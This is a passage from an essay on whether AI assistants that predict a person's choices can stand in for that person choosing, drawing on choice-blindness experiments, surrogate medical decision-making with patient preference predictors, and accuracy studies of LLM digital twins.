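Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues offer some guesses about why people want to choose. Things we choose for ourselves usually suit us better than things other people choose for us, so we may have come to find choosing rewarding in general. We also learn more from rewards we get through our own actions, because we can repeat those actions. Ana gets neither benefit in our example, so a sceptic could say that her wish to choose is a once-useful habit that no longer helps her.

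That conclusion would be premature. People may enjoy company because their ancestors were safer in groups, but it doesn't follow that friendship is worthless to someone who is already safe. An explanation of why we want something can weaken the case for its value if our wanting it was the only evidence. Ana has other reasons, such as wanting to think about her husband, and experiments with shapes don't test whether those reasons are good. The experiments are fairly good evidence that many people value choosing for more than what it gets them, but they can't show that people are right to.

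### Explaining a choice you didn't make

Psychologists have produced something very like the case we imagined earlier, in which Ana found a receipt timed to her lunch break and came to believe that she had picked the bowl herself.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. A researcher showed each participant photographs of two women whom an independent group had judged equally attractive (Scientific American, *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*). On some trials the researcher secretly gave the participant the photograph they had turned down. Many failed to notice and explained why they had chosen it. The researchers named this "choice blindness".

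Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards confirmed that the effect was real, which makes it less likely that participants noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. Their explanations for faces they had rejected were also as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as those for faces they had chosen.

Since the faces were equally attractive, some people may have had little preference between them. That is less plausible in the experiment by Hall and colleagues (2010), which swapped tastes and smells instead. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

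Feeling that you chose something is therefore poor evidence that you did. A company that makes an AI assistant could probably give customers that feeling quite easily, for example by showing them a few alternatives after the purchase had gone through.

The results also weaken the case for using endorsement to check the assistant. Suppose it mistakenly buys the lamp. Ana looks at the picture, decides that she would have picked the lamp herself, and explains that the brass will go with the door handles. Her approval would be sincere, but she would be wrong about what she would have picked. To test whether the assistant selects what she would have, its makers need to record her choice before she sees its selection. The fifteen students who said they would have made the same decision as the doctors may also have been wrong, because they said so after reading what the doctors decided.

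Endorsement may still have value. People noticed some of the swaps, so their approval carries some information. A person who comes to like a thing for her own reasons really does like it, even if she is wrong about how she got it. If Ana's approval matters because it makes the bowl good for her, as Dworkin thought, then her approval of the lamp may make the lamp just as good for her. The assistant would then have much less reason to get her choice right.

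### What people would hand to an AI

The algorithms in the shape experiment chose better or worse than the participants and were not designed to match anyone's own selection. Surveys about today's AI agents have the same limitation, but they cover tasks people care about more than shapes.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one task from each area and rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), if the AI could do the whole task.

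Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Creative work averaged 1.93, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, at 1.51. People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. In most cases, they wanted it to do part of the task. An experiment that compares only choosing with not choosing can't measure that preference.

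People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted to hand over less. This finding is the most relevant to Ana, because a perfect forecast wouldn't remove that worry. But the association was weak. With the other factors in the analysis held constant, extremely worried people wanted only about 0.3 points less automation than people who weren't worried at all. The difference between people who trusted the AI completely and those who didn't trust it at all was about 1.9 points. Much of the present reluctance to delegate may therefore come from doubt that the AI will do the job properly, though this kind of survey can't establish causes.

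How much a task affected someone's long-term well-being or identity made no detectable difference to how much of it they would hand over. This is some evidence against the idea that people guard the choices that express who they are. However, the analysis adjusted for the area of life, so it mostly compared tasks within an area, such as one creative task with another. It could easily have missed a tendency for people to keep whole areas to themselves.

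Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how they wanted the AI to do the task, and concluded that many wanted it to do much of the work while they stayed involved or kept the final say. In about a quarter of the answers, people asked the AI both to help or collaborate and to carry out the task itself. Fewer (8.8%) explicitly demanded to review, approve or override what it did. One person wanted the AI to find a time for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". This is the Proposed arrangement, and for an appointment it probably keeps everything most people would want to keep.

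## Predicting the choices of patients who cannot choose (2007–2026)

A patient in a coma cannot approve an operation, so a surrogate, usually a close relative, has to decide for her. In many countries the surrogate should follow *substituted judgement*, the rule of deciding as the patient would have decided if able. The surrogate therefore tries to do for the patient what the assistant does for Ana, but cannot ask the patient to approve the choice, as an assistant can ask its user to approve an appointment.

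*The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007) traces the rule to nineteenth-century cases about "lunatics" with more income than they needed. When a relative asked for a share and the court had no other legal way to grant it, the court could ask whether the lunatic would have given the money if he had been of sound mind. Courts later applied the same reasoning to organ donation, sterilisation and medical treatment. English judges have rejected the rule. One judge, quoted in *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and Best Interests*, held that a court must consider the patient's wishes and values but decide by his best interests, not by what he would have decided.

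Where the rule of substituted judgement applies, surrogates should still first follow any wishes the patient stated while competent, ideally in a written advance directive (Funer and Hempeler, 2026, *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*). If there are none, they use substituted judgement, and if nobody knows anything about her values, they do what is best for her. Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't make key decisions when they are needed, and few have a directive that fits their situation.

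### Relatives as predictors

Relatives often mispredict what treatment a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them as surrogate or when the two had already discussed treatment.

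The figure is rougher than it looks. Johansson and Broström (2008), in *Turning failures into successes*, point out that many such studies count a surrogate who is unsure as having predicted that the patient would want treatment. Broström also doubts that the studies measure the right thing. A healthy man filling in a questionnaire gives his actual opinion about an imaginary coma, whereas substituted judgement concerns the opinion he would have if he were in the coma and could somehow think clearly about it. His wife might mispredict his answers and still know what he would decide in the coma, but this possibility offers little reassurance because nobody could ever check it.

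### Would have chosen, but when?

In *What the patient would have decided*, Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) argue that the rule is incomplete. It requires the surrogate to imagine the patient as competent, but doesn't specify how competent, in what mood, or with which beliefs. They say the surrogate could imagine the patient as she was when last competent, as she was at the height of her powers, as she typically was, or as she would be in ideal conditions, with all the facts and plenty of time.

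Suppose a retired teacher spent her last competent week frightened and refusing all treatment, although at fifty she would have accepted any treatment that gave her another summer. Under the first version of the rule, her son should refuse treatment for her, and under the second he should accept it. A perfect predictor could work out her choice under either version, but not which version her son should use.

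Sim and Wrigley (2026), in *Proxy consent to clinical research participation*, reach a similar conclusion by analysing what "would have chosen" means. On a standard account, it is true that someone would have chosen an option if she chooses it in the possible world most like ours in which she can choose. But several worlds may be equally like ours, and she may choose differently in them. Ana has this problem only in a mild form, as with the two doors of the shop, because we need only imagine her going out at lunchtime to choose a present. The problem is more serious for the teacher, because we have to imagine her with the mental capacities whose loss made the decision necessary.

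### Respecting someone who can't decide

Brudney (2009), in *Beyond Autonomy and Best Interests*, rejects the usual view that a surrogate extends a patient's self-determination by correctly identifying and following what she would have chosen. He argues that because the patient has lost the capacity to decide, other people are "no longer in a position either to respect or to disrespect that capacity". He thinks asking what she would choose still matters because it helps others treat her in keeping with the particular person she has been, a value he calls authenticity.

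According to Sim and Wrigley, Brudney and John Lantos later distinguished agency, which concerns single decisions, from authenticity, which concerns a whole life. This is close to Enoch's distinction between having the final say and living in line with one's commitments. Both distinctions imply that a surrogate or a machine can protect a patient's authenticity but can't exercise her agency for her.

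Broström goes further and suggests that the point of asking what the patient would have wanted may be to recognise that she has a perspective of her own, rather than to get the answer right. On this view, a surrogate who asks sincerely and gets it wrong has done her no moral harm. Similarly, Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* suggests that what matters may be people wrestling with the question together. Both ideas explain why a daughter might feel she had let her father down by reading his answer off a screen. But they seem too generous to the surrogate, since a Jehovah's Witness who wakes to find that his sister agreed to a blood transfusion is unlikely to feel that her sincerity makes up for it.

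### Two predictors

If accuracy does matter, software might help. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would predict a patient's choice from facts about similar people. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes the P4, a version based on the patient's own records.

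| | Population predictor (2014) | Personalised predictor (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect | Survey answers from many people about treatment in imaginary situations, with their age, sex, religion and so on | The patient's emails, posts, medical records, questionnaires and recorded talks with doctors |
| 2. Build | A statistical model of which characteristics go with which preferences | A language model, already trained on general text, that engineers train further on her records ("fine-tuning") |
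| 3. Ask | Enter the patient's characteristics and the medical situation | Put the decision to the model in words |
| 4. Receive | The probability that she would want the treatment | Her likely preference, how strong and certain it is, and how she would want others to decide |

Earp and colleagues illustrate the difference with S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her through a tube. The first system might report that most young women of her background would not, while the second might find signs in her own writing that she would.

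Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler imagined for their predictor. It could be something for the doctors and family to discuss, a weak default that holds unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values can override. The strong default comes fairly close to substitution.

Nobody has yet completed and tested the P4 as Earp and colleagues designed it. A team including Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had criticised the P4, built a similar system with other machine-learning methods. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that this system's accuracy reached 70.6%. That is close to the 68% for relatives, though the two figures came from different people answering different questions.

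### Whose reasons?

Critics of the population predictor had objected that a decision on S's behalf should rest on her own reasons. If doctors withdraw the tube because 80% of women like her would refuse it, they are acting on what other women said. This seems wrong even if S would have refused it too.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that the personalised predictor answers this objection by learning from S herself. Fine-tuning adjusts a model already trained on data from millions of strangers, and the model relies on patterns in that data when the patient's records don't cover the decision. For example, it might have learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. It could then predict, perhaps correctly, that a patient who likes both would refuse.

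This complaint has two parts. One is that such a system doesn't track what the patient wants. If she had liked the same food and films but wanted life support, it would have made the same prediction, like the assistant that buys Ana blue things whatever her preferences. A perfect predictor wouldn't have this fault. The other part is that the machine doesn't understand her reasons, even when it has detected them. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't require such understanding of people, and they doubt that anyone would think it disrespectful to rely on a relative who knows from a recent conversation what the patient would want, but not why.

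They are right about the relative, but in their example the patient had talked to somebody about what she wanted, and a prediction involves no such conversation.

### Evidence and acts of will

Funer and Hempeler build their objection on this point. A directive is better evidence than a prediction because it records a preference that the patient actually formed. They also quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who called directives "performative" in their work on surrogates, meaning that a patient who makes one not only gives evidence of her preference but also settles the matter in advance, as far as she can.

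Suppose advance directives matched what patients would later have chosen 80% of the time, and a predictor's answers matched 95% of the time. If a directive were only evidence of what the patient would choose, doctors should set it aside whenever the prediction differed. But if it is an act of will, doctors should follow it anyway, just as an executor should follow a legal will even when an algorithm predicts with high confidence that the dead man would have preferred to leave his house to his niece.

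The bioethicist Marco Annoni makes a similar objection to the P4 in an exchange that Marchegiani summarises. He argues that respecting a patient's autonomy means following something she decided, and that an inclination a machine finds in her emails isn't a decision. Earp and colleagues now accept that respect for autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, and that a directive should come before a prediction. They still think that using a patient's own words respects her former autonomy to some degree.

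The remaining dispute is partly about what to call the thing we respect by following a prediction. The objection applies equally to the surrogate's guess, which is also an inference. Funer and Hempeler accept that a predictor could be useful when a patient has left no instructions. Nobody has shown that a surrogate who is right two times in three serves that patient's autonomy better than a predictor would.

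### The defence of 2026

Earp and colleagues usually answer their other critics by comparing the predictor with current practice. When critics object that its predictions can never be certain, they reply that no surrogate is certain either. Some critics say that people show a flattering version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues respond that people may do the same when they discuss future care with a doctor and their family, and that the predictor can leave social media out. Another objection is that relatives may feel pressure to justify disagreeing with the predictor. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives already have to justify disagreeing with doctors, and that they could decline to use the predictor.

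They argue that a predictor no more accurate than relatives could still work faster, share the burden of a terrible decision, and help patients who have no relatives. Some of this is speculative, and they admit that a machine that contradicts a grieving husband might well make his burden heavier.

Their most important concession is that the system should recommend what fits the patient's deeper values, even when she would have chosen otherwise. If she would have refused an injection only because she was terrified of needles, it should still recommend the treatment, as Enoch also concluded about his patient with the same fear. A perfect predictor of choices, such as Ana's assistant, would therefore be unsuitable for the hospital.

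It also creates a problem for testing, because the researchers mainly test predictions by comparing them with what competent people say they would choose. A system that correctly predicted every refusal made out of fear would score perfectly on that test, yet it would give bad advice by its designers' own standard.

### Quoting the patient instead

Marchegiani's main argument is that the predictor is either unnecessary or harmful. If the patient's records contain evidence of what she wanted, her family should read it for themselves. If the records contain no such evidence, the predictor produces a plausible guess that looks as if it came from her.

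In the example, Alice is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. She may have messaged a friend last month that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and brain-damaged on a machine. That message is more informative than a prediction, because her family can see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. Or she may have spent years repeating her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin, and recently admitted her doubts to one friend. A fine-tuned model would probably give more weight to the many messages repeating the teaching than to the few expressing doubt.

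Marchegiani therefore proposes a retrieval tool that would search Alice's records and show her family what she said for and against, with dates and sources. The tool would expose more of her private life than a prediction does, and it might return a mixed list, such as her registration as an organ donor beside a message about not wanting to leave her children.

The dilemma omits the kind of record most people probably leave, which contains no decisive message but hundreds of remarks that are each weak evidence of what they would want. Statistical models are good at combining such evidence. The retrieval tool sounds better than a machine that talks in Alice's voice, but if it gives her family thirty ambiguous quotations, they still have to predict what she would have wanted, and the inaccuracy of relatives' predictions was the original problem.

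Funer and Hempeler would rather avoid the need to predict patients' wishes. They want developers to put at least as much effort into digital tools that help people think about future treatment, and record and revise their wishes, as into prediction. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns for advance directives have had little success. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead changes decisions at the end of life.

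The two approaches can be combined. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested that the P4 could draft a directive while the patient is still well, for her to correct and approve. This is the Proposed arrangement, applied some years before the treatment decision. Her signature turns a sentence the software wrote as a forecast, such as "no ventilator if I can't recover", into an instruction. As with Ana's click, how much of her own judgement the instruction contains will depend on whether she would have signed something else.

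### If the patient could answer

Nobody in this debate thinks that doctors should consult a predictor instead of asking a patient who can decide for herself. When the predictor is wrong nearly a third of the time, the risk of error is reason enough to ask her. If the predictor were perfect, the reason for asking would be less obvious.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) mentions the standard view that doctors should respect a capable adult's refusal of treatment even if they knew with complete certainty that she would later regret it, because she has a "right to be wrong". This suggests that her likely knowledge of what is best for her is not the only reason to ask her.

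(Not everyone accepts this. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, Brudney and Lantos think that we ought to respect a refusal of life-saving treatment only when it fits the values the patient has lived by.)

The right to be wrong shows that a person's choice can outweigh her welfare. But it doesn't settle Ana's question, because a perfect predictor would copy her mistake. To find out whether the *act* of deciding matters, we need a case in which the choice is the same whether or not she makes it herself.

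If a sedated patient will wake tomorrow and her operation can safely wait a day, it seems clear that doctors should wait and ask her, even if a perfect predictor shows that she would agree to it. They would have no reason to wait if the only purpose of asking patients were to avoid getting their choices wrong.

Wilkinson and colleagues consider a similar argument about age limits. Many places forbid tattoos before 18, and if we could predict what a teenager will want at 18, perhaps we wouldn't need to make him wait. The argument works if the wait is meant to reveal what he will want, but not if it is meant to let him decide as an adult.

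Broström's list of reasons for respecting people's actual choices helps to show what the sedated patient would lose. Broström argues that none of these reasons straightforwardly justifies following a choice that someone would have made but didn't. With a perfect predictor, however, one of them does seem to apply to such a choice.

| Why respect an actual choice? | Does a perfect prediction serve the same purpose? |
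|---|---|
| Deciding develops the ability to decide | No |
| People feel good about deciding for themselves | Not unless they believe they decided |
| People are the best judges of their own interests | Yes, because the prediction copies their judgement |
| Choosing freely may be valuable in itself | No |
| Deciding makes people accountable | No |
| By telling others what she wants, a person gives them a reason to act | No, because she hasn't told them anything |

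Fear of error explains only the third row. The last row seems to matter most for the sedated patient. One operation is unlikely to develop her character, and she may not enjoy making the decision, but it is her body, and the surgeon needs her permission, not just an accurate belief that she would give it. A sceptic could say that our conviction is a habit from when predictions were unreliable. Perhaps it is, but the sceptic must then accept that the patient would have no grounds for complaint if she woke to find the operation done.

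The agreement among bioethicists is a reason for the assistant to ask Ana before it spends her money, or to get a general permission. It isn't a reason for her to go to the shop, because a patient who signs the form for the operation her surgeon recommends has given permission without comparing twelve treatments. Accurate predictions for unconscious patients wouldn't be a reason for her to stay away either, because they would replace someone else's guess, whereas Ana's assistant replaces a decision she could have made herself.

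### A patient whose values are still forming

Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether a predictor could help with decisions about children's treatment by forecasting what the children will want as adults. Their example is Hannah, who is 12. Treatment for leukaemia has damaged her heart, and without a transplant she will probably die within months. She understands this, refuses the transplant and wants to go home. The case is based on Hannah Jones in Britain, who later changed her mind, had the transplant and said at 18 that she was glad she had.

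A predictor might have shown the doctors that Hannah would be glad, which is different from showing what she would have chosen. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish what the adult Hannah would decide if she could travel back and make the decision herself from whether she will later endorse what others decided. Most of the evidence concerns later endorsement, and it is biased because only the children who survive can say whether they are glad.

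The decision may also shape the values by which she will judge it.

| Later preferences | After a transplant, she favours | After no transplant, she favours | Selections she will endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | the transplant | the transplant | the transplant |
| Self-reinforcing | the transplant | no transplant | both |
| Self-negating | no transplant | the transplant | neither |

The middle column supposes that she lives long enough to have a view. In the first row, there is a view for the predictor to find. In the second, the predictor will look right whatever it recommends, and in the third it will look wrong. These rows match the steady, suggestible and contrary versions of Ana, except that here the treatment changes the person, not an announcement. With a very young child, the predictor has even less to go on and would have to rely mostly on what other people's children grew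 up to want.

Even a correct forecast wouldn't have the authority of a patient's earlier wishes. A woman who signs a directive is deciding about her own future. The adult Hannah doesn't exist yet, may never exist, and can't have a right to decide for the child. It is also unclear which adult should count, since she may think differently at 18, 40 and 70. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that such forecasts can't support substituted judgement, but could help adults judge a child's best interests or give an older child something to think about.

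They add that being free to refuse may have allowed Hannah to change her mind. If doctors had forecast her later agreement and operated at once against her will, she might have remained opposed to the transplant, which would have made the forecast wrong.

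## AI models of individual people (2024–2026)

Hannah's doctors could have checked a forecast of her adult wishes only by waiting for her to grow up. A model of a healthy adult is much easier to test, because the adult can answer the same questions as the model.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test of this kind, run at Stanford. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview transcript and asked it to answer the survey as that person would.

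The model gave the same answer as the person about 69% of the time. People repeated about 81% of their own answers two weeks later, so the researchers divided the first figure by the second to get a score of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this is not a raw agreement rate. Someone who heard that an assistant was "85% accurate" might expect 15 wrong choices in every 100, but the raw figure implies 31.

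The division is reasonable if people change their answers at random, since nobody could predict that. But people also change their minds for reasons. If Ana favours the bowl on Monday and the lamp a fortnight later, after her husband breaks his old lamp, a perfect predictor would get both answers right. People's own consistency is therefore a useful benchmark but not a limit on how accurate a predictor could be.

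In November 2026 the researchers revised the paper, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, for the first three rows below. The last row shows results for an open-weight model that they also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. The right-hand column shows each figure divided by people's own consistency, which was 79.5% in this version.

| What the model had about the person | Same answer as the person | Divided by 79.5% |
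|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% | 76% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same, plus training on other participants | 75.2% | 95% |

Two years of better models seem to have done little to improve predictions from the interview alone, though the change in people's consistency suggests that the scores in the two versions weren't based on exactly the same answers. Deleting 80% of each transcript also made little difference, lowering agreement only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

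The participants also played economic games for real money, which is closer to shopping than answering a survey. Here the extra information didn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with both the interview and the survey answers was off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everybody. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The simulated players came closer than real people to the choices that earn the most money.

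### Doing better than the average

A model of Ana should at least beat a predictor that gives everyone the average answer, since that predictor contains no information about her, but this turns out to be hard.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models that each imitate one person. Each twin had its person's answers to 500 questions on topics such as personality, money and reasoning. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The scoring gave credit for near misses. If Ana answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 4, the twin is off by 2 out of a possible 6 and scores 67%.

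The twins averaged about 75%, but random answers would have scored 63%, and twins given only 14 demographic facts did about as well as those given all 500 answers. The full twins better reflected differences between people. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with those of the people they modeled, which is low but higher than the demographic twins achieved. A conventional statistical model would have needed answers from about 180 people to each new question to match that correlation.

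In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain how a model can score well while missing most of what is particular to a person. Suppose people rate the blue bowl 60 out of 100 on average, and Ana rates it 85. A model that predicts 62 for Ana misses 23 of the 25 points by which she differs from the average. It can still score well on average if most other people's ratings are close to 60.

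In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for each person was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in how people differed from the average persisted, so most of what the model missed wasn't noise. It mainly concerned particular questions rather than a general tendency to give high or low answers. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Richer descriptions of the person and newer models helped little, and fine-tuning made the model worse at predicting this part.

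That is discouraging for anyone building Ana's assistant, which would have to predict preferences like her liking for one bowl. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that digital twins can reproduce the average result of an experiment while providing little information about which people differ from it. If each twin were paired with the wrong person, the average would stay the same. That might not matter to a pollster, but Ana's assistant would be choosing a present based on someone else's preferences.

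The November 2026 results are somewhat better. When Park and colleagues gave the model only demographic facts, it agreed with the person 61% of the time and with a model that had no information about the person 75% of the time. When they gave it the interview and survey answers, the figures were 73% and 64%. This version also clearly beat the average at predicting personality scores. So the newest models pick up something individual, at least about attitudes and personality, though not yet about choices in the games.

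A model's accuracy seems to depend on whether the person has already told it something close to the answer. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-question personality test as those people. The posts didn't consistently make the models' answers more accurate, and longer selections didn't reliably reduce the errors. The study used old models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. By contrast, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, built models of customers from their product reviews and used them to choose between pairs of products. They report that the models predicted the customers' preferences with 87.73% accuracy. Reviewers often mention which features they care about, which is closer to the answer than a captioned holiday photo usually is.

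Ana's record probably contains plenty of evidence about toilet paper, which she buys every month. It contains much less about anniversary presents, because she buys one a year and tries not to give the same thing twice.

### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose Ana's assistant were right 99% of the time, far better than any of these systems. If it made twenty selections a week, it would still make about one mistake every five weeks.

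Ana might easily forgive the wrong shampoo, but she can't tell from a 99% average which ten of her thousand choices will go wrong. If 990 are groceries and ten are presents, an assistant could get every present wrong and still be right 99% of the time.

Showing that an assistant is *always* right is even harder. Suppose Ana tests it on 300 choices, writing down her own choice each time before she sees the forecast, and it matches her every time. If its true error rate were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 1%. She can't conclude that it is zero, because an assistant with an error rate of 0.5% would get all 300 right more than a fifth of the time. To be as confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 tests without a mistake. The result would still apply only to choices like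 the ones she tested.

Each test also requires Ana to choose. She can test the assistant in Predicted only, where she goes to the shop and compares her choice with its forecast, but not in Substituted, where she makes no choice. Once an assistant takes over completely, there is no new evidence that it is right about her, and the existing evidence gets older.

### The same route for different reasons

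The tests described so far compare a model's answers with the person's. Two recent studies also compare the reasons behind those answers, which matters for Ana because a present is supposed to reflect her reasons for choosing it.

In *My Digital Twin Walks the City*, Izquierdo Garcia, Ureña-Pliego and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 people with a personalised AI agent. People and agents navigated the same city routes using the same street-level images. At every junction, they chose a direction and tagged the visible features that influenced their choice.

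People and agents agreed on the route with a Cohen's kappa of 0.377, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If every junction had offered two equally popular options, this would mean they made the same choice about 69% of the time.

The people and their agents agreed much less about the reasons for their choices. The researchers measured this by dividing the number of tags they shared by the total number of different tags they used. For example, if Ana tags a street "safe", "green" and "quiet", and her agent tags it "green", "wide" and "lively", they share one of five tags, an overlap of 0.2. The overlap in the study was 0.24, and in 49% of decisions the person and the agent had no tag in common. The agents systematically gave safety less weight than people did.

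In some of those decisions, the person and the agent must also have chosen differently. But assuming two equally popular options at each junction, they disagreed at only about 31% of them, so in at least 18% of decisions they made the same choice without sharing any reason for it.

The tags are only reports of reasons, and the choice blindness experiments showed that people can sincerely explain choices they never made. An agent's tags may be no better a guide to what produced its choice. Some of the mismatch could be ordinary inconsistency, so it would help to know how often people use the same tags when they walk the same route twice.

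*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) argues that agreement between people's choices and a model's doesn't show that the same process produced them. For instance, people's sensitivity to price is unstable in a way that the models' is not. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), people and their digital twins explained their reactions to marketing material, and the twins' explanations were more deliberate in style than the people's.

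### Do people mind the wrong reasons?

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the US and the UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. The table shows the three replies for someone who values caring for friends above achievement, and how often participants chose each kind of adviser across all eight dilemmas.

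| What the adviser shares with you | Advice | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | You can't sustain a friendship if you overextend yourself | 40% |

The top two rows are the most relevant to Ana's case, because the decision is the same in both and only the reasons differ. The gap of about two points between them could easily be due to chance. When an adviser recommended the decision that people's values favoured, sharing their reasons as well made no detectable difference.

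This is weak evidence that reasons don't matter. Participants who cared about reasons could pick the adviser in the bottom row, and many may have wanted to hear the best case against their own inclination. The researchers also inferred "your decision" from the questionnaire instead of asking people what they would do. Someone who asks for advice still has to decide, so a bad reason does less harm in advice than in a purchase that has already gone through.

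Participants also considered new tasks, such as answering an apology or giving money to charity. In 12% of cases they wouldn't consult any of the three advisers, and in 38% they wouldn't let any of them act on their behalf. Those who did let one act still showed no clear preference for shared reasons. A survey cited in *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) found a similar gap in shopping, where 74% of people would delegate routine tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase on its own.

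### Does the bowl have to come from Ana's reasons?

Whether a present loses representative value is a separate question from whether people mind. Suppose two AI assistants each buy the same blue bowl on Ana's behalf, as a present for her husband. One selects it because her messages show she has noticed that he likes blue. The other selects it because people of her age and income tend to buy bowls.

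Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, hold that a real digital twin would have to produce "the right outputs for the right reasons". They imagine a model of the philosopher Derek Parfit that correctly outputs that he enjoyed photography. The model might base this on the fact that many men like him did, or on a record of the many trips on which he photographed Venice. Only the record has anything to do with why Parfit liked taking photographs.

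As described, the statistical assistant has the same fault as the assistant with the blue rule, because it would have bought the bowl even if Ana had favoured the lamp. To test whether reasons matter in themselves, we have to suppose that it gets her choice right in every situation.

But then the predictor can't ignore Ana's reasons. To be right even in situations that never come up, such as her husband's lamp breaking in the spring, it must respond in some way to everything that would have affected her choice. The agents that gave too little weight to safety could match people's choices on well-lit streets, but they would presumably go wrong on a dark one. A mismatch in reasons is therefore often a sign that the predictor will fail in other situations.

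The assistant might still respond to her reasons indirectly. It may have no record of her husband's remark about chess, but it can infer from how long she looks at chess sets online that something has made her think of them. Its selection would always match her choice, even though its calculation would not include the remark.

For the reading lamp in Ana's own corner of the flat, this seems fine, since the assistant doesn't have to represent why she likes brass, which she may not know herself. Her reasons matter more for a present. If her husband asks why she gave him a chess set, "because of what you said in the spring" correctly explains why she would have chosen it. But it is at best a roughly true explanation of why this chess set arrived if the assistant worked only from her browsing, and much closer to the truth if the assistant used the remark.

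So representative value doesn't require shared reasons in every case, but some of what a present can reflect does depend on them.

One objection is that Ana's own choices might fail this test. She may say she took the bowl because he likes blue, when she actually took it because it was at eye level. This is a good reason not to require an assistant to match the reasons people *give*.

### Three anniversaries

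We could suppose that Ana would have learned nothing from shopping for one bowl. That is much harder to believe if the assistant buys every present for years. The comparison is then between Ana as she is after being handed each present and Ana as she would have been if she had kept shopping.

1. In the first year, both would choose the blue bowl. But the shopper picks up the chess set as well, and realises that she misses playing with her husband. The other Ana is on a train and realises nothing of the kind.
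2. In the second year, the shopper would therefore choose the chess set. The other Ana would choose a vase to go with the bowl.
3. In the third year, the shopper and her husband have been playing all winter, and she would choose a chess clock. The other Ana would choose a second vase.

An assistant that follows Ana as she is now buys a bowl and two vases. Each year it selects what she would have chosen if she had gone to the shop that day. An assistant that follows Ana as she would be if she had never had an assistant buys a bowl, a chess set and a clock. Both could truthfully advertise that they always select "what you would have chosen", but they buy different things after the first year.

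Pettit's rule is that a helper should follow what you would choose as you are now, which favours the actual Ana over the shopper. It is also her money and her marriage, and the chess set would puzzle her. Forecasts about the shopper become less reliable each year, because each depends on the one before. If the assistant had a 90% chance of getting each year's change right, its chance of getting all ten years right would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Nobody could check the forecasts, because there is no shopper to ask, so an assistant's maker could defend almost any purchase as something Ana would have grown to want.

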